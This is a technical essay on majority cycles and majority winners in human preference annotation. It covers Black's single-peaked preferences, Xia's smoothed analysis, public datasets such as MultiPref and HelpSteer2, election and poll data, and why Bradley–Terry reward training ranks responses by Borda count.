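The third kind of population, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948, can't have cycles. Suppose that the responses differ only in length and that each annotator has an ideal length. On either side of that ideal, the annotator likes responses less the further they are from it. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. Given a short, a medium and a long answer, an annotator who likes the medium one best may rank the long one second or last, but no annotator ranks the medium one last.

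If the annotators in an odd panel are ordered by the length of their favorite response, the middle annotator's favorite is the majority winner. The middle annotator and everyone whose favorite is longer or the same prefer it to any shorter response, and together they make up more than half of the panel. The same argument works against any longer response. The argument uses no probabilities, so it holds for every odd panel, regardless of how the annotators were recruited or whether they copied each other.

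Lackner and Lackner note that only 2ⁿ⁻¹ rankings are single-peaked for a given order of n responses, which is 512 out of 3.6 million for ten responses. Under IC, three annotators' rankings of three responses are single-peaked for some order in 168 of 216 cases, by their formula. With 25 annotators, the chance falls to about 0.01%, but a majority winner still exists more than 90% of the time, so most majority winners under IC arise from rankings that are not single-peaked.

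A partial version is more plausible, since some annotators might judge mainly by length while others care about tone or accuracy. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) discusses simulations by the political scientist Richard Niemi in which the group's preferences were more likely to be consistent when more voters had single-peaked preferences.

A calculation with three responses, A, B and C, suggests why. Suppose B is the medium-length response, 20% of the population is spread evenly over the four single-peaked rankings, and the rest rank at random. Three of the four single-peaked rankings place B above A, and three place it above C. B therefore has 0.2 × 3/4 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 55% support against each rival, which makes it the population's majority winner. But its lead is so small that the sample-size bound from the previous section requires 738 annotators to guarantee B a 95%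 chance of winning.

### Annotators from different cultures

Annotators in one project may come from different countries or professions, so a single culture may not describe them all. Xia (2020), in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice*, studies this with a method that computer scientists developed for analyzing algorithms. An adversary tries to produce a cycle by choosing a culture for each annotator from a permitted set. Each annotator then independently draws a ranking from the assigned culture. The adversary can coordinate the choice of cultures in any way but cannot control the random draws.

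Xia proves that, for a fixed number of responses, there are only two possibilities as the panel grows. If no mixture of the permitted cultures has a cycle, even one that includes ties, the probability of a cycle in the panel falls exponentially whatever the adversary does. If some mixture has such a cycle, the adversary can keep the probability above a fixed positive level for infinitely many panel sizes. (The theorem assumes that every ranking has at least some minimum probability in every permitted culture.)

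For example, suppose every annotator follows a Mallows model with the same central ranking, but φ varies between 0.1 and 0.8. On every pair, careful and careless annotators alike are more likely to prefer the item that the central ranking places higher. Every mixture of them therefore has consistent majorities, and cycles disappear as the panel grows.

If the central rankings vary, the mixture can have a cycle even when each group is consistent on its own. Suppose one third of the annotators have the central ranking ABC, one third BCA and one third CAB, all with φ = 0.5. An annotator prefers A to B with probability 2/3 in the first and third groups and 5/21 in the second, which averages 52.4%. The same average holds for B over C and for C over A, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

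Xia finds the theorem reassuring because it means cycles may not be a big concern in some natural settings. Those settings have to favor some responses over others. If the permitted cultures treat all responses alike, the adversary can mix them evenly and get IC, where every pair is tied, so the good case is impossible. How reassuring the theorem is for annotation therefore depends on how much annotators from different groups agree about which responses are better.

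Liu and colleagues allow an even stronger adversary for part of the panel. As we saw, majority winners still disappear under their Luce model, as responses are added, when a few annotators rank arbitrarily. They describe this result, Corollary 3.8, as holding whenever more than half of the annotators follow the model, but the formal condition on the number k of arbitrary annotators is stricter:

$$k < m - \lceil m/2\rceil$$

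This rules out cases with two arbitrary annotators out of five, or even one out of three. The proof bounds the chance that a given response wins and multiplies it by the number of responses. With two arbitrary annotators out of five, a rival is certain to beat a response only if all three other annotators prefer the rival. So many responses have no such rival that the bound does not go to zero.

The condition is probably stricter than necessary. Under IC with three annotators, one annotator can choose any ranking without changing the probability of a majority winner. The other two rank at random, so relabeling the responses turns any choice by the first annotator into any other. The probability is still about 2.78/√n, even though the corollary does not cover this case.

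### A clear winner that users would not choose

A majority winner among annotators may not be the response users want. One reason is sampling error, which Regenwetter and colleagues study and which usually shrinks as the panel grows. But annotators may also differ systematically from users, and then a larger panel only gives a more accurate estimate of the annotators' preferences.

A shared liking for long answers is a simple example. Suppose that users belong to the three equal camps ABC, BCA and CAB, so they have no majority winner. The annotators come from the same camps, but half of them ignore their own tastes and rank the responses by length, which gives ABC. The share of annotators who prefer A to C is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3, or two thirds. Among users, two thirds prefer C to A. A also beats B among the annotators, by 83% to 17%, so it is their clear majority winner. (A becomes the winner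 as soon as more than a quarter of annotators judge by length.)

A panel of 25 unbiased annotators from this population would have a majority winner about 12% of the time, while with the bias, A is the majority winner about 96% of the time. A team that took frequent majority winners as a sign of good data would therefore prefer the biased panel, and hiring more annotators with the same bias would make A even more likely to win.

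## What real annotation data show

No published study appears to have counted how often annotators comparing responses to the same prompt have a majority winner, or how often their majorities form a cycle. This would require several people to judge every pair among at least three responses to one prompt, but most public datasets have only two responses per prompt or only one annotator per pair. The nearest evidence comes from rankings of AI models and from elections and polls, where majority winners are usually more common than under Impartial Culture (IC). Liu and colleagues write that cyclic preferences also occur in real data, citing a 2001 article by Kurrild-Klitgaard about voters in a large electorate.

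### Public annotation datasets

Some datasets have enough annotators but too few responses per prompt. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual labels behind two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Four people judged each pair in MultiPref, and three to five judged each pair in HelpSteer2. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs for 5,323 prompts, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). That is about two pairs per prompt, and comparing three responses with one another takes three. HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is larger, with 40,476 pairs and more than 6,400 annotators, but it has only two responses for each prompt.

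PRISM's 1,500 participants compared responses from 21 language models, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that only one person judged the responses to each prompt.

The last of these papers also introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that comes closer to what we need. It has 2,582 prompts that each have four responses and at least ten annotators. But each annotator only picked a favorite. Someone who picks A prefers it to B, C and D, but we don't learn how they would rank those three, so half of their six pairwise preferences are missing.

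| Dataset | Responses compared | Annotators | Agreement (weighted kappa) | Obstacle to counting winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 2 | 4 per pair | 0.268 | Too few pairs per prompt |
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | 3–5 per pair | 0.389 | Only one pair per prompt |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2 | 3–5 per pair | 0.890 after filtering | Only one pair per prompt |
| PRISM | Several | 1 per prompt | – | No majorities |
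| Community Alignment | 4 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | – | Favorites only |
| OpenAssistant | Several | Several | – | Rankings merged into one |

OpenAssistant is a 2023 dataset in which several volunteers ranked the same set of replies. The project merged their rankings with ranked pairs, a voting rule that accepts majorities from the strongest to the weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle. The merged ranking has no cycles even if the volunteers' majority preferences do, so a count of cycles would have to start from the individual rankings.

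Annotators' favorites, which Community Alignment records, can prove that a majority winner exists, because a response that more than half of the annotators pick beats every other response. But favorites miss most majority winners under impartial culture (IC), where every ranking is equally likely. With 11 annotators and four responses, a majority winner exists about 84% of the time under IC, but by a binomial calculation, more than half of the annotators pick the same favorite only 14% of the time.

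The same limitation affects a much larger survey in the same paper. The polling company YouGov showed 15,000 people in five countries 20 of 60 prompts each, so about 5,000 people chose among the four responses to each prompt. Two of the four were at opposite ends of a scale of values, such as traditional and secular, and a third was balanced between them. If people's preferences over these three are single-peaked, majority preferences among them can't form a cycle. Single-peaked preferences seem plausible here, but checking for them would require people's second choices as well.

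Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had three people judge three responses to each of 107 prompts about life in Malaysia. This would be enough for a small count of majority cycles if the participants had compared the responses, but they marked each one as acceptable or not. Votes of this kind can never form a cycle. The number of people who accept only A, minus the number who accept only B, equals the difference between the total acceptances of A and B. The majority therefore favors whichever response has more acceptances, and a ranking by totals can't be circular.

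On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that several viewpoints are valid, but random acceptance would give about the same figure. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each decision were independent, with that same probability of acceptance, a response would get at least two acceptances 72% of the time, and at least two of the three responses would do so on 80% of prompts. The study suggests that many prompts have several responses that most people find acceptable, but it doesn't measure how people would choose between them.

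### Agreement before and after filtering

The kappa values in the table measure how much annotators agree beyond chance. Zero means chance-level agreement, and one means perfect agreement. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements, such as "much better" against "much worse", more heavily than small ones. Under IC, kappa would be zero on average. The unfiltered values for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are clearly above zero, so their annotators share some preferences, though they are far from unanimous.

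The value of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference is not comparable, because its creators removed much of the disagreement first. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair and discarded the pair if those three were too far apart. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) took similar steps with direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 responses. Kappa rose from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 after they kept the three closest labels and removed the 10% of pairs with the most disagreement, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

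This procedure can create agreement where there is none. Suppose five annotators choose between A and B by tossing coins. At least three must give the same answer, because five votes can't split more evenly than 3–2. Keeping the three most similar labels therefore always produces perfect agreement.

Filtering of this kind may help train a reward model, since it also removes careless answers. But like the 70% agreement rule mentioned at the start, it can hide cycles, so counting them requires the raw labels.

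Even the raw labels may not have a clear majority. In MultiPref, annotators called the pair a tie in 26% of their judgments. If the other judgments were coin tosses, three or more of the four annotators would prefer the same response only 29% of the time. Real annotators agree more than that, but a panel of four that can also declare ties is still poorly suited to finding majority winners.

### Winners among models

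In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) looked for majority winners among AI models rather than among individual responses. Much of their data comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see the outputs of two models and vote for the better one. They made seven tables of win rates, covering text, images, video, vision and search. Each table had one model that beat all the others.

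These winners are not just luck. If all models were equally good and different people judged each pair, the text-to-image table, with eight models, would have a majority winner 6% of the time, and the text-to-text table, with five, 31% of the time (n/2ⁿ⁻¹ for n models). Both tables would have one only 2% of the time. But it isn't surprising that some models are better than others, especially when a table includes the strongest model of its time alongside much weaker ones.

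In four of the seven tables, the majority preferences among the options below the winner are not transitive. In the text-to-image table, for example, model A beats every rival with between 60% and 74% of the votes. Among those rivals, B beats D with 52%, D beats C with 52%, and C beats B with 51%, which forms a cycle below the winner, as in the pattern described at the start.

The cycle may be due to chance. The standard error of a share based on m votes is about 0.5/√m, so a pair needs about 2,500 votes for a 52% share to be two standard errors above one half, and about 10,000 for a 51% share. For three of the tables, Gharat and colleagues required only one comparison between each pair of models. A single vote counts as a 100% majority, so some of the apparent inconsistencies in those tables could depend on one person's choice.

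Individual prompts may have no majority winner even when one model is a well-established winner overall. Suppose models A, B and C each answer many prompts, half of type 1 and half of type 2. On every type 1 prompt, 45% of people rank the responses ABC, 20% rank them BCA and 35% rank them CAB. On type 2 prompts, B and C trade places in these rankings. The table shows the resulting majorities.

| Comparison | Type 1 prompts | Type 2 prompts | All prompts |
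|---|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 80% | 45% | 62.5% |
| A preferred to C | 45% | 80% | 62.5% |
| B preferred to C | 65% | 35% | 50% |

On type 1 prompts, model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. On type 2 prompts, the cycle runs in the opposite direction. No prompt has a majority winner, but A comfortably beats both B and C when we average over prompts.

Conversely, combining prompts can create a cycle even when each prompt has a majority winner. Suppose everyone ranks the models ABC on a third of the prompts, BCA on another third and CAB on the rest. Everyone agrees on each prompt, but when we combine the prompts, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. The prompts take the place of the voters in Condorcet's example. A cycle on a leaderboard may therefore reflect models with different strengths, even if the voters have the same tastes.

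### Elections and polls

In elections, unlike in annotation datasets, many people rank the same options. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports a majority winner in all but two of 538 ranked elections in the United States and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. It reports one in only 73.6% of 22,309 online polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS), where anyone can set up a vote on any topic. A tie counts as no winner in these figures, which matters for polls with few voters.

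Andrew Myers, who runs the service, studied 10,354 of its non-political polls. He found cycles in 17% of polls with at least ten votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. Under IC, the chance of a cycle would rise slightly with the number of voters and then level off. We would expect such a steep fall if most groups have real majority preferences and small samples sometimes fail to reflect them. The larger polls may also differ in other ways, such as having clearer favorites.

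The simplest comparison with IC uses 883 three-candidate contests, extracted from 84 elections in the records of Britain's Electoral Reform Society. The contests had between 350 and 1,957 voters each, and 0.7% of the contests had a cycle. IC predicts 8.8% for electorates of this size, about 12 times as many. The CIVS polls vary in their number of options, but cycles in polls with at least 100 votes are rarer than IC predicts even for three options, and IC predicts more cycles when there are more options.

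Older surveys give a higher figure. Van Deemen reviewed 37 studies of 265 elections of all sizes and counted 25 cycles, or 9.4%. This is probably an overestimate, because researchers are more likely to write about an election with a cycle than one without. The cycles found in recent public elections had narrow margins. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, one of the three majorities in the cycle was 11,370 votes to 11,322.

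These results suggest that IC is too pessimistic for large groups, but annotation panels more closely resemble the small polls, in which cycles are more common. Political candidates also differ from AI responses. Voters often place candidates on a left-right line, which makes single-peaked preferences more likely, while responses can differ in length, accuracy and tone at the same time. Several responses from one language model may also be almost identical, whereas candidates usually have distinct positions.

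### Cycles that do not come from annotators

Research on language models contains many other cycles, but they don't show how often human annotators' preferences form one. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats the metrics of a benchmark as voters. In its example, GPT-4 is the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and then GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 is the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gives the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and then Qwen1.5. If each metric has one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

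Gordienko and colleagues looked for such cycles in the results of HELM MMLU, which tests 23 language models on questions from 57 academic subjects. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the subjects, which is unsurprising given how many combinations they searched. There are 1,771 ways to choose three models out of 23. Under IC, three voters produce a cycle in one case out of 18, so we would expect about 98 cycles for each subject and each set of three metrics.

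A single language model's repeated choices can also form cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In almost every combination of model and task, the choices were too inconsistent to be explained by random variation around one ranking. Developers who replace many annotators with one language model therefore can't assume that its comparisons will be consistent.

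Finally, some datasets contain cycles because researchers put them there. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called CyclicPreference to test whether their preference model could represent cycles. Success on this dataset shows what the model can learn, but it provides no evidence about how often cycles arise in ordinary annotation.

### How small samples create cycles

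If someone collects three labels for each pair of responses, the majority labels can form cycles on 19% of prompts even when the population's majority preferences have no cycles. Such a result is therefore not strong evidence that people's majority preferences are cyclic.

Consider a population in which 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of preferring A to B and B to C are both 1.5, so the odds of preferring A to C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. The population's majorities are therefore consistent, and A is the winner. Now suppose that different people judge each pair. With one label per pair, the labels form a cycle if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or if all three results go the other way. The probability is

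$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.31 + 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.69 = 0.22$$

With more labels, we replace each preference share with the probability that most of the labels for that pair agree with the population's majority.

| Labels per pair | Probability of an apparent cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 9 | 12% |
| 25 | 4% |
| 101 | 0.04% |

Going from one label to three barely helps, because the preferences here are only moderately strong and a majority of three people often differs from the population's majority. Pairs with a more even split would need even more labels, as the sample-size bound for finding a majority winner also implies.

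Having only a few labels per comparison distorts other measurements too. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) want the share of reward functions that prefer A to match the share of people who do. They point out that comparing a model's prediction with the share in a small sample gives a biased estimate of the model's error. If the true share is p and there are m independent labels, the sample share has a variance of p(1 − p)/m, which adds to the average squared error even if the model is perfect. For p = 0.6 and three labels, the sample share has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

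### Testing for real cycles

To tell whether annotators have cyclic majority preferences, we need to compare the number of cycles in the data with the number that would appear even if those preferences weren't cyclic. Chawla and colleagues make this comparison for language models, and we can adapt it for people.

Their test starts from *strong stochastic transitivity*. This condition requires that if at least half of the choices favor A over B and at least half favor B over C, then the share favoring A over C is at least as large as each of the other two shares. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies it, as does any model that gives each option a fixed score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score.

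The researchers first order the items by average win rate. For each group of three, they measure how far the share preferring the top item to the bottom one falls short of what the condition requires, then average these shortfalls. Next, they fit a curve that turns differences in average win rate into choice probabilities, without assuming it is logistic. They simulate choices from this curve to estimate how large the average shortfall would be with one underlying ranking and random noise. If the real shortfall is much larger than the simulated ones, a single ranking explains the data poorly.

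The simulated data should match the real data in how many labels each pair has and which annotators judged which pairs. Separate panels tend to produce more cycles than one panel that judges every pair, so a simulation with the wrong overlap in who judged each pair would give a misleading baseline.

Preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer A to C. The condition requires the last share to be at least 80%, but A still beats both B and C, so there is no cycle. All seven tables of win rates that Gharat and colleagues made violate the condition but have a majority winner.

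Showing that a particular set of responses has a real cycle takes many more labels. All three majorities have to be real, so the evidence for the cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest majority. If the population has a cycle with three 60–40 majorities and we test each at the usual 5% level, the normal approximation implies that we would need about 240 independent labels per pair to have an 80% chance of confirming all three. With three labels per pair, even a unanimous vote would not pass the test, because three annotators choosing at random would all pick a given response one time in eight.

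A more practical study would ask a small odd number of people to rank the same three or four responses, repeat this for thousands of prompts, and compare the number of cycles with simulations from a model without cyclic majority preferences. This could give a reasonable estimate of how common such preferences are, though it wouldn't identify which prompts have them. If some people also ranked the same responses twice, the researchers could separate lasting differences in taste from people changing their minds.

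### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* gives the most detailed account of what annotators disagree about. The researchers found conflicting preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where every annotator had only a slight preference or none. They drew up a list of possible causes from 100 of these pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers labeled the causes in 50 new pairs from each. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

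| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Annotators also disagreed over refusals. In MultiPref, 20% of the disagreements involved two responses that both refused the request but in different ways, while the HelpSteer2 sample had no such cases.

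The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences rather than annotator mistakes. The frequencies support this, but they are based on the judgments of people who read the responses afterwards, and the annotators might have given other reasons. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappa values of 0.59 and 0.58.

If length were the only cause of disagreement, preferences would probably be single-peaked and majority cycles would be rare. But length often comes together with format, complexity or taste. One person may want a short answer even if it is badly organized, while another may care mostly about headings and a third about technical detail. When people weigh several qualities differently, majority cycles become possible.

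Ambiguous prompts also divide annotators. In an example from HelpSteer2, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes the server in the first person, and the other imitates its command line. People who read the request differently will prefer different responses. If annotators read a prompt in three or more ways, their majority preferences can form a cycle, as with the camps described earlier.

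Annotators' recorded traits don't fully explain which of them agree with each other. Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that preferences depend on context. Dividing a panel by age or country may therefore leave much of the disagreement within each group.

There is some evidence of distinct camps among people who judged the same kind of moral dilemmas that Chawla and colleagues gave to language models. Their model explained the human choices best with a mixture of rankings, equivalent to about 2.6 equally common ones. This is evidence that people don't all share one ranking, but such a mixture can still have a majority winner.

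Annotators' disagreements also depend on which responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares two ways of generating four responses to everyday prompts. At least one response reflected traditional values in 15% of the sets when the researchers sampled responses independently from one model, and in 60% when they asked the model to write four responses with diverse values. People who care about tradition can't express that preference if none of the responses reflects it, and their choices may then depend on length or format. Community Alignment uses the second method for its first-turn responses, with one ordinary response added, so its annotators may disagree more about values than annotators who compare independent samples. A count of majority winners from one kind of dataset wouldn't necessarily apply to the other, even if the same people judged both.

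## Whether a reward model finds the majority winner

A reward model doesn't always give its highest score to the majority winner. Standard Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average win rate, and the response with the best average may lose a majority vote to another. For a large panel comparing three responses under Impartial Culture (IC), a majority winner exists and gets the top score about 82% of the time. In another 9% of cases, a majority winner exists but a different response gets the top score, and in the remaining 9% there is no majority winner. These figures assume that every pair gets the same number of comparisons and that the model can give each response any score.

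### What scores can represent

Liu and colleagues say that a reward model captures the majority preferences if it scores A above B whenever most annotators prefer A to B. They prove that, without ties, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

We have already seen that if the majority preferences contain a cycle, no scores can agree with all of them. If there is no cycle, such scores exist. There is a majority winner, which we give the highest score. Removing it can't create a cycle, so the remaining responses also have a majority winner, which gets the next-highest score. We continue until every response has a score.

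To fit people's preferences exactly, the score differences in a Bradley–Terry model must match the sizes of the majorities as well as their directions. In an example from the previous section, 80% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer A to C. Scores of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C agree with all three majorities, but no scores fit all three percentages. Odds multiply under the model, so odds of 4 for A over B and 1.5 for B over C imply odds of 6 for A over C, or 86% instead of 65%. Training can therefore only approximate the percentages, and the resulting scores can put the options in a different order.

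### What Bradley–Terry training finds

Let p(A, B) be the share of annotators who prefer A to B, and let σ be the logistic function that turns a score difference into a probability. If every pair gets the same large number of comparisons, training minimizes

$$-\sum_{A\neq B} p(A,B)\,\log \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For response A this gives

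$$\sum_{B\neq A}\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)=\sum_{B\neq A}p(A,B)$$

The left side is the total of A's predicted win rates, and the right side is the total of its actual win rates. Adding 1/2 to both sides makes the left side the sum of σ(x − r(B)) over all responses B, including A itself, at x = r(A), because σ(0) = 1/2. This sum is the same increasing function of x for every response, so a response with a higher total of actual win rates must have a higher score.

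That total is the response's *Borda count*. It is equivalent to holding an election with n candidates in which each voter gives n − 1 points to their first choice, n − 2 to their second, and so on down to zero. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry scores and Borda counts put the responses in the same order. They add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the order, because otherwise a response that everyone prefers to all the others would need an infinite score.

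*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people in which the Borda count doesn't pick the majority winner. Two people rank three options y1 > y2 > y3, and the other three rank them y3 > y1 > y2. The majority winner is y3, which beats each of the others 3–2. But the Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place, 1 for each second and 0 for each last, so y1 comes first with 7 points, ahead of y3 with 6 and y2 with 2.

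Solving the equations above gives scores of about 1.55 for y1, 1.24 for y3 and 0 for y2.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| y1 preferred to y2 | 100% | 82% |
| y3 preferred to y2 | 60% | 78% |
| y1 preferred to y3 | 40% | 58% |

The majorities don't form a cycle, so some scores agree with all of them, such as 2 for y3, 1 for y1 and 0 for y2. Training doesn't produce such scores because every annotator prefers y1 to y2. To bring the predicted preference for y1 over y2 closer to 100%, training raises y1's score above y3's, even though most annotators prefer y3 to y1.

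More than half of the group puts y3 first, so the reward model can miss most people's favorite response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that y3 would win if y2 were removed. Adding y2 reverses the order of y1 and y3, although nobody changes their mind about those two and everyone thinks y2 is worse than y1.

With three responses, B overtakes a majority winner A only if B's margin over C is larger than A's margin over C plus twice A's margin over B. In the example, y1's margin over y2 is 5, which is larger than 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The majority winner cannot come last, because it wins more than half of the votes in each of its comparisons, and the average share across all responses is exactly half.

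### How often the majority winner comes first

We can calculate the exact rate under IC for a large panel and three responses, A, B and C. Let X and Y be A's margins over B and C, and let Z be B's margin over C. A is the majority winner if X and Y are both positive. It has the highest Borda count if 2X + Y − Z and X + 2Y + Z are both positive.

In a large panel the three margins are jointly normal, so after rescaling we can treat them as a random direction in three-dimensional space. Each of the four conditions restricts the direction to one side of a plane, and together they form a cone with four faces. The angle between two neighboring faces is 180° minus the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the two conditions. Those correlations are 2√2/3 and √2/3, each occurring twice, which gives two angles of 160.5° and two of 118.1°. The cone covers a fraction of all directions equal to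 the sum of these angles, minus 360°, divided by 720°. This is 27.4%, and multiplying by three possible winners gives

$$\frac{3}{2\pi}\left[\arccos\frac13+\arcsin\frac{\sqrt2}{3}\right]=0.8221$$

A majority winner exists with probability 0.9123, so the Borda count finds 90.1% of the winners that exist. This agrees with Merlin and colleagues, who say the Borda count misses almost 10%. They also cite a proof that, under IC, no other rule giving fixed points for each position finds the majority winner more often.

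For more responses, we can model A's margin over B in a large panel as q(A) − q(B) plus an error specific to that pair. The q's and the errors are independent normal variables with the same variance, which reproduces the correlation of 1/3 between two of A's margins. Integrating numerically over these variables gives the following approximate values for the Borda count.

| Responses | A majority winner exists | It exists and has the highest Borda count | Share of winners found |
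|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91.2% | 82.2% | 90.1% |
| 5 | 74.9% | 64% | 85% |
| 10 | 51.1% | 43% | 84% |
| 100 | 8.8% | 8.2% | 93% |

When there are few options, the Borda count misses more majority winners as options are added, as in the computer calculations that Merlin and colleagues cite, but by 100 responses the trend has reversed. To beat 99 rivals despite the errors, a response typically needs a q about three standard deviations above average, which only one response in 740 has. Majority winners are therefore rare among 100 responses, but they are usually far ahead. The Borda count averages the errors over all rivals, so it nearly always puts such a response first.

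With three annotators and three responses, however, the majority winner never has a lower Borda count than another response, because it gets at least four of the six votes in its comparisons and no other response can get more than four. But it can tie for first place, as when two annotators rank the responses ABC and the third ranks them BCA. Such ties occur in 18 of the 204 combinations of rankings that have a majority winner.

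### When annotators are more alike

Merlin and colleagues report that the Borda count finds the majority winner more often when voters are more similar under the urn model, or when preferences are single-peaked. We can calculate the size of this improvement for three responses and a large panel under the Impartial Anonymous Culture (IAC).

We need the fraction of possible cultures in which A beats both rivals but B has a higher Borda count than A. Let x be A's margin over B as a share of the population, and let L = (1 − 3x)/2. Measuring volume as we did for the 15/16 limit gives

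$$60\int_0^{1/3}\left(\frac{L^4}{24}+\frac{xL^3}{12}\right)dx=\frac{1}{72}$$

There are six ways to choose A and B, so the Borda count misses an existing majority winner in 6/72, or 8.3%, of cultures. A majority winner exists in 15/16 of cultures, so the Borda count finds 41/45, or 91.1%, of the winners. This is only one percentage point more than under IC.

It helps much more if annotators share a view of which responses are better. In the Luce model, and in a Mallows model with φ below 1, the best response is more likely to beat any given rival than the second-best is, so it has the highest Borda count and wins a majority against every other response. In a large enough panel from either model, the majority winner almost always has the highest Borda count. Merlin and colleagues describe another model with this property, in which each voter draws a numerical value for every option.

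A reward model can fail to choose the majority winner even when annotators are very similar because they fall into two camps. Suppose a share s of the population ranks the responses y3, y1, y2 and everyone else ranks them y1, y2, y3. Then y3 gets an average of 2s Borda points per person, and y1 gets 2 − s. If s is between one half and two thirds, y3 is the majority winner but y1 has the higher Borda count, and the reward model becomes more likely to choose y1 as the panel grows.

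### Which responses annotators compare

The derivation assumed that every pair gets the same number of comparisons. In practice, the pairs depend on which responses developers sample. If they draw both responses in each pair independently from a language model, and the model produces response B with probability w(B), the same argument shows that training orders responses by

$$\sum_B w(B)\,p(A,B)$$

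where p(A, A) counts as 1/2. This is A's win rate against a typical response from that language model.

In the example with five people, y1's win rate minus y3's is w(y2)/2 − 1/10. So y1 comes first if y2 makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses, and y3 comes first if y2 makes up less. Two teams could ask the same people for their preferences and get opposite results because one team's language model writes y2 more often.

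Near-duplicate responses can have the same effect. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change the winner under the Borda count. Extra paraphrases of a weak response increase its share of the comparisons, which favors the response that beats it by the largest margin.

When majorities form a cycle, leaving one pair out of the dataset can determine which option the reward model ranks first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers three camps with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. If the camps are the same size and each pair is compared equally often, all three options get the same fitted score. If the dataset lacks comparisons between A and C, the model learns only that A beats B and B beats C, so it ranks A first. Omitting the comparisons between A and B puts B first, and omitting those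 between B and C puts C first.

### Scores that depend on features

We have also assumed that training can adjust each score separately. A real reward model calculates its scores from features of the text, so changing one score changes others. Ge, Halpern and colleagues study rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They prove that training with the Bradley–Terry loss, or a broad class of similar losses, can produce a reward that contradicts even a unanimous preference. They also prove that the trained reward can disagree with the majority on some pairs even when another weighted sum would agree with it on every pair.

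An earlier result by Noothigattu and colleagues had shown that Bradley–Terry training can disagree with majorities, but it relied on some pairs having more comparisons than others. The result of Ge and colleagues holds even when all pairs have the same number and each annotator's own ranking follows a weighted sum of the features. (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report an incorrect value in the proof, but say that correcting it preserves the theorem.)

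A simplified version of their construction shows how this happens. Responses a, b and c have the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Sixty percent of annotators give the two features weights of 1 and 5, so they rank the responses abc. The other 40% use weights of −5 and 1, so they rank them cba. Annotators split 60–40 on every pair, so the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. With these features, even spacing requires a weight of about 0.27 on the first feature and zero on the second.

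Suppose we add an altered copy of each response, with the first feature lowered by a tiny amount and the second raised by five times as much. Both groups prefer every copy to its original. If the alteration is small enough, the fitted weights barely change, so the reward model still gives almost no weight to the second feature. It therefore scores every copy below its original, even though every annotator prefers the copy.

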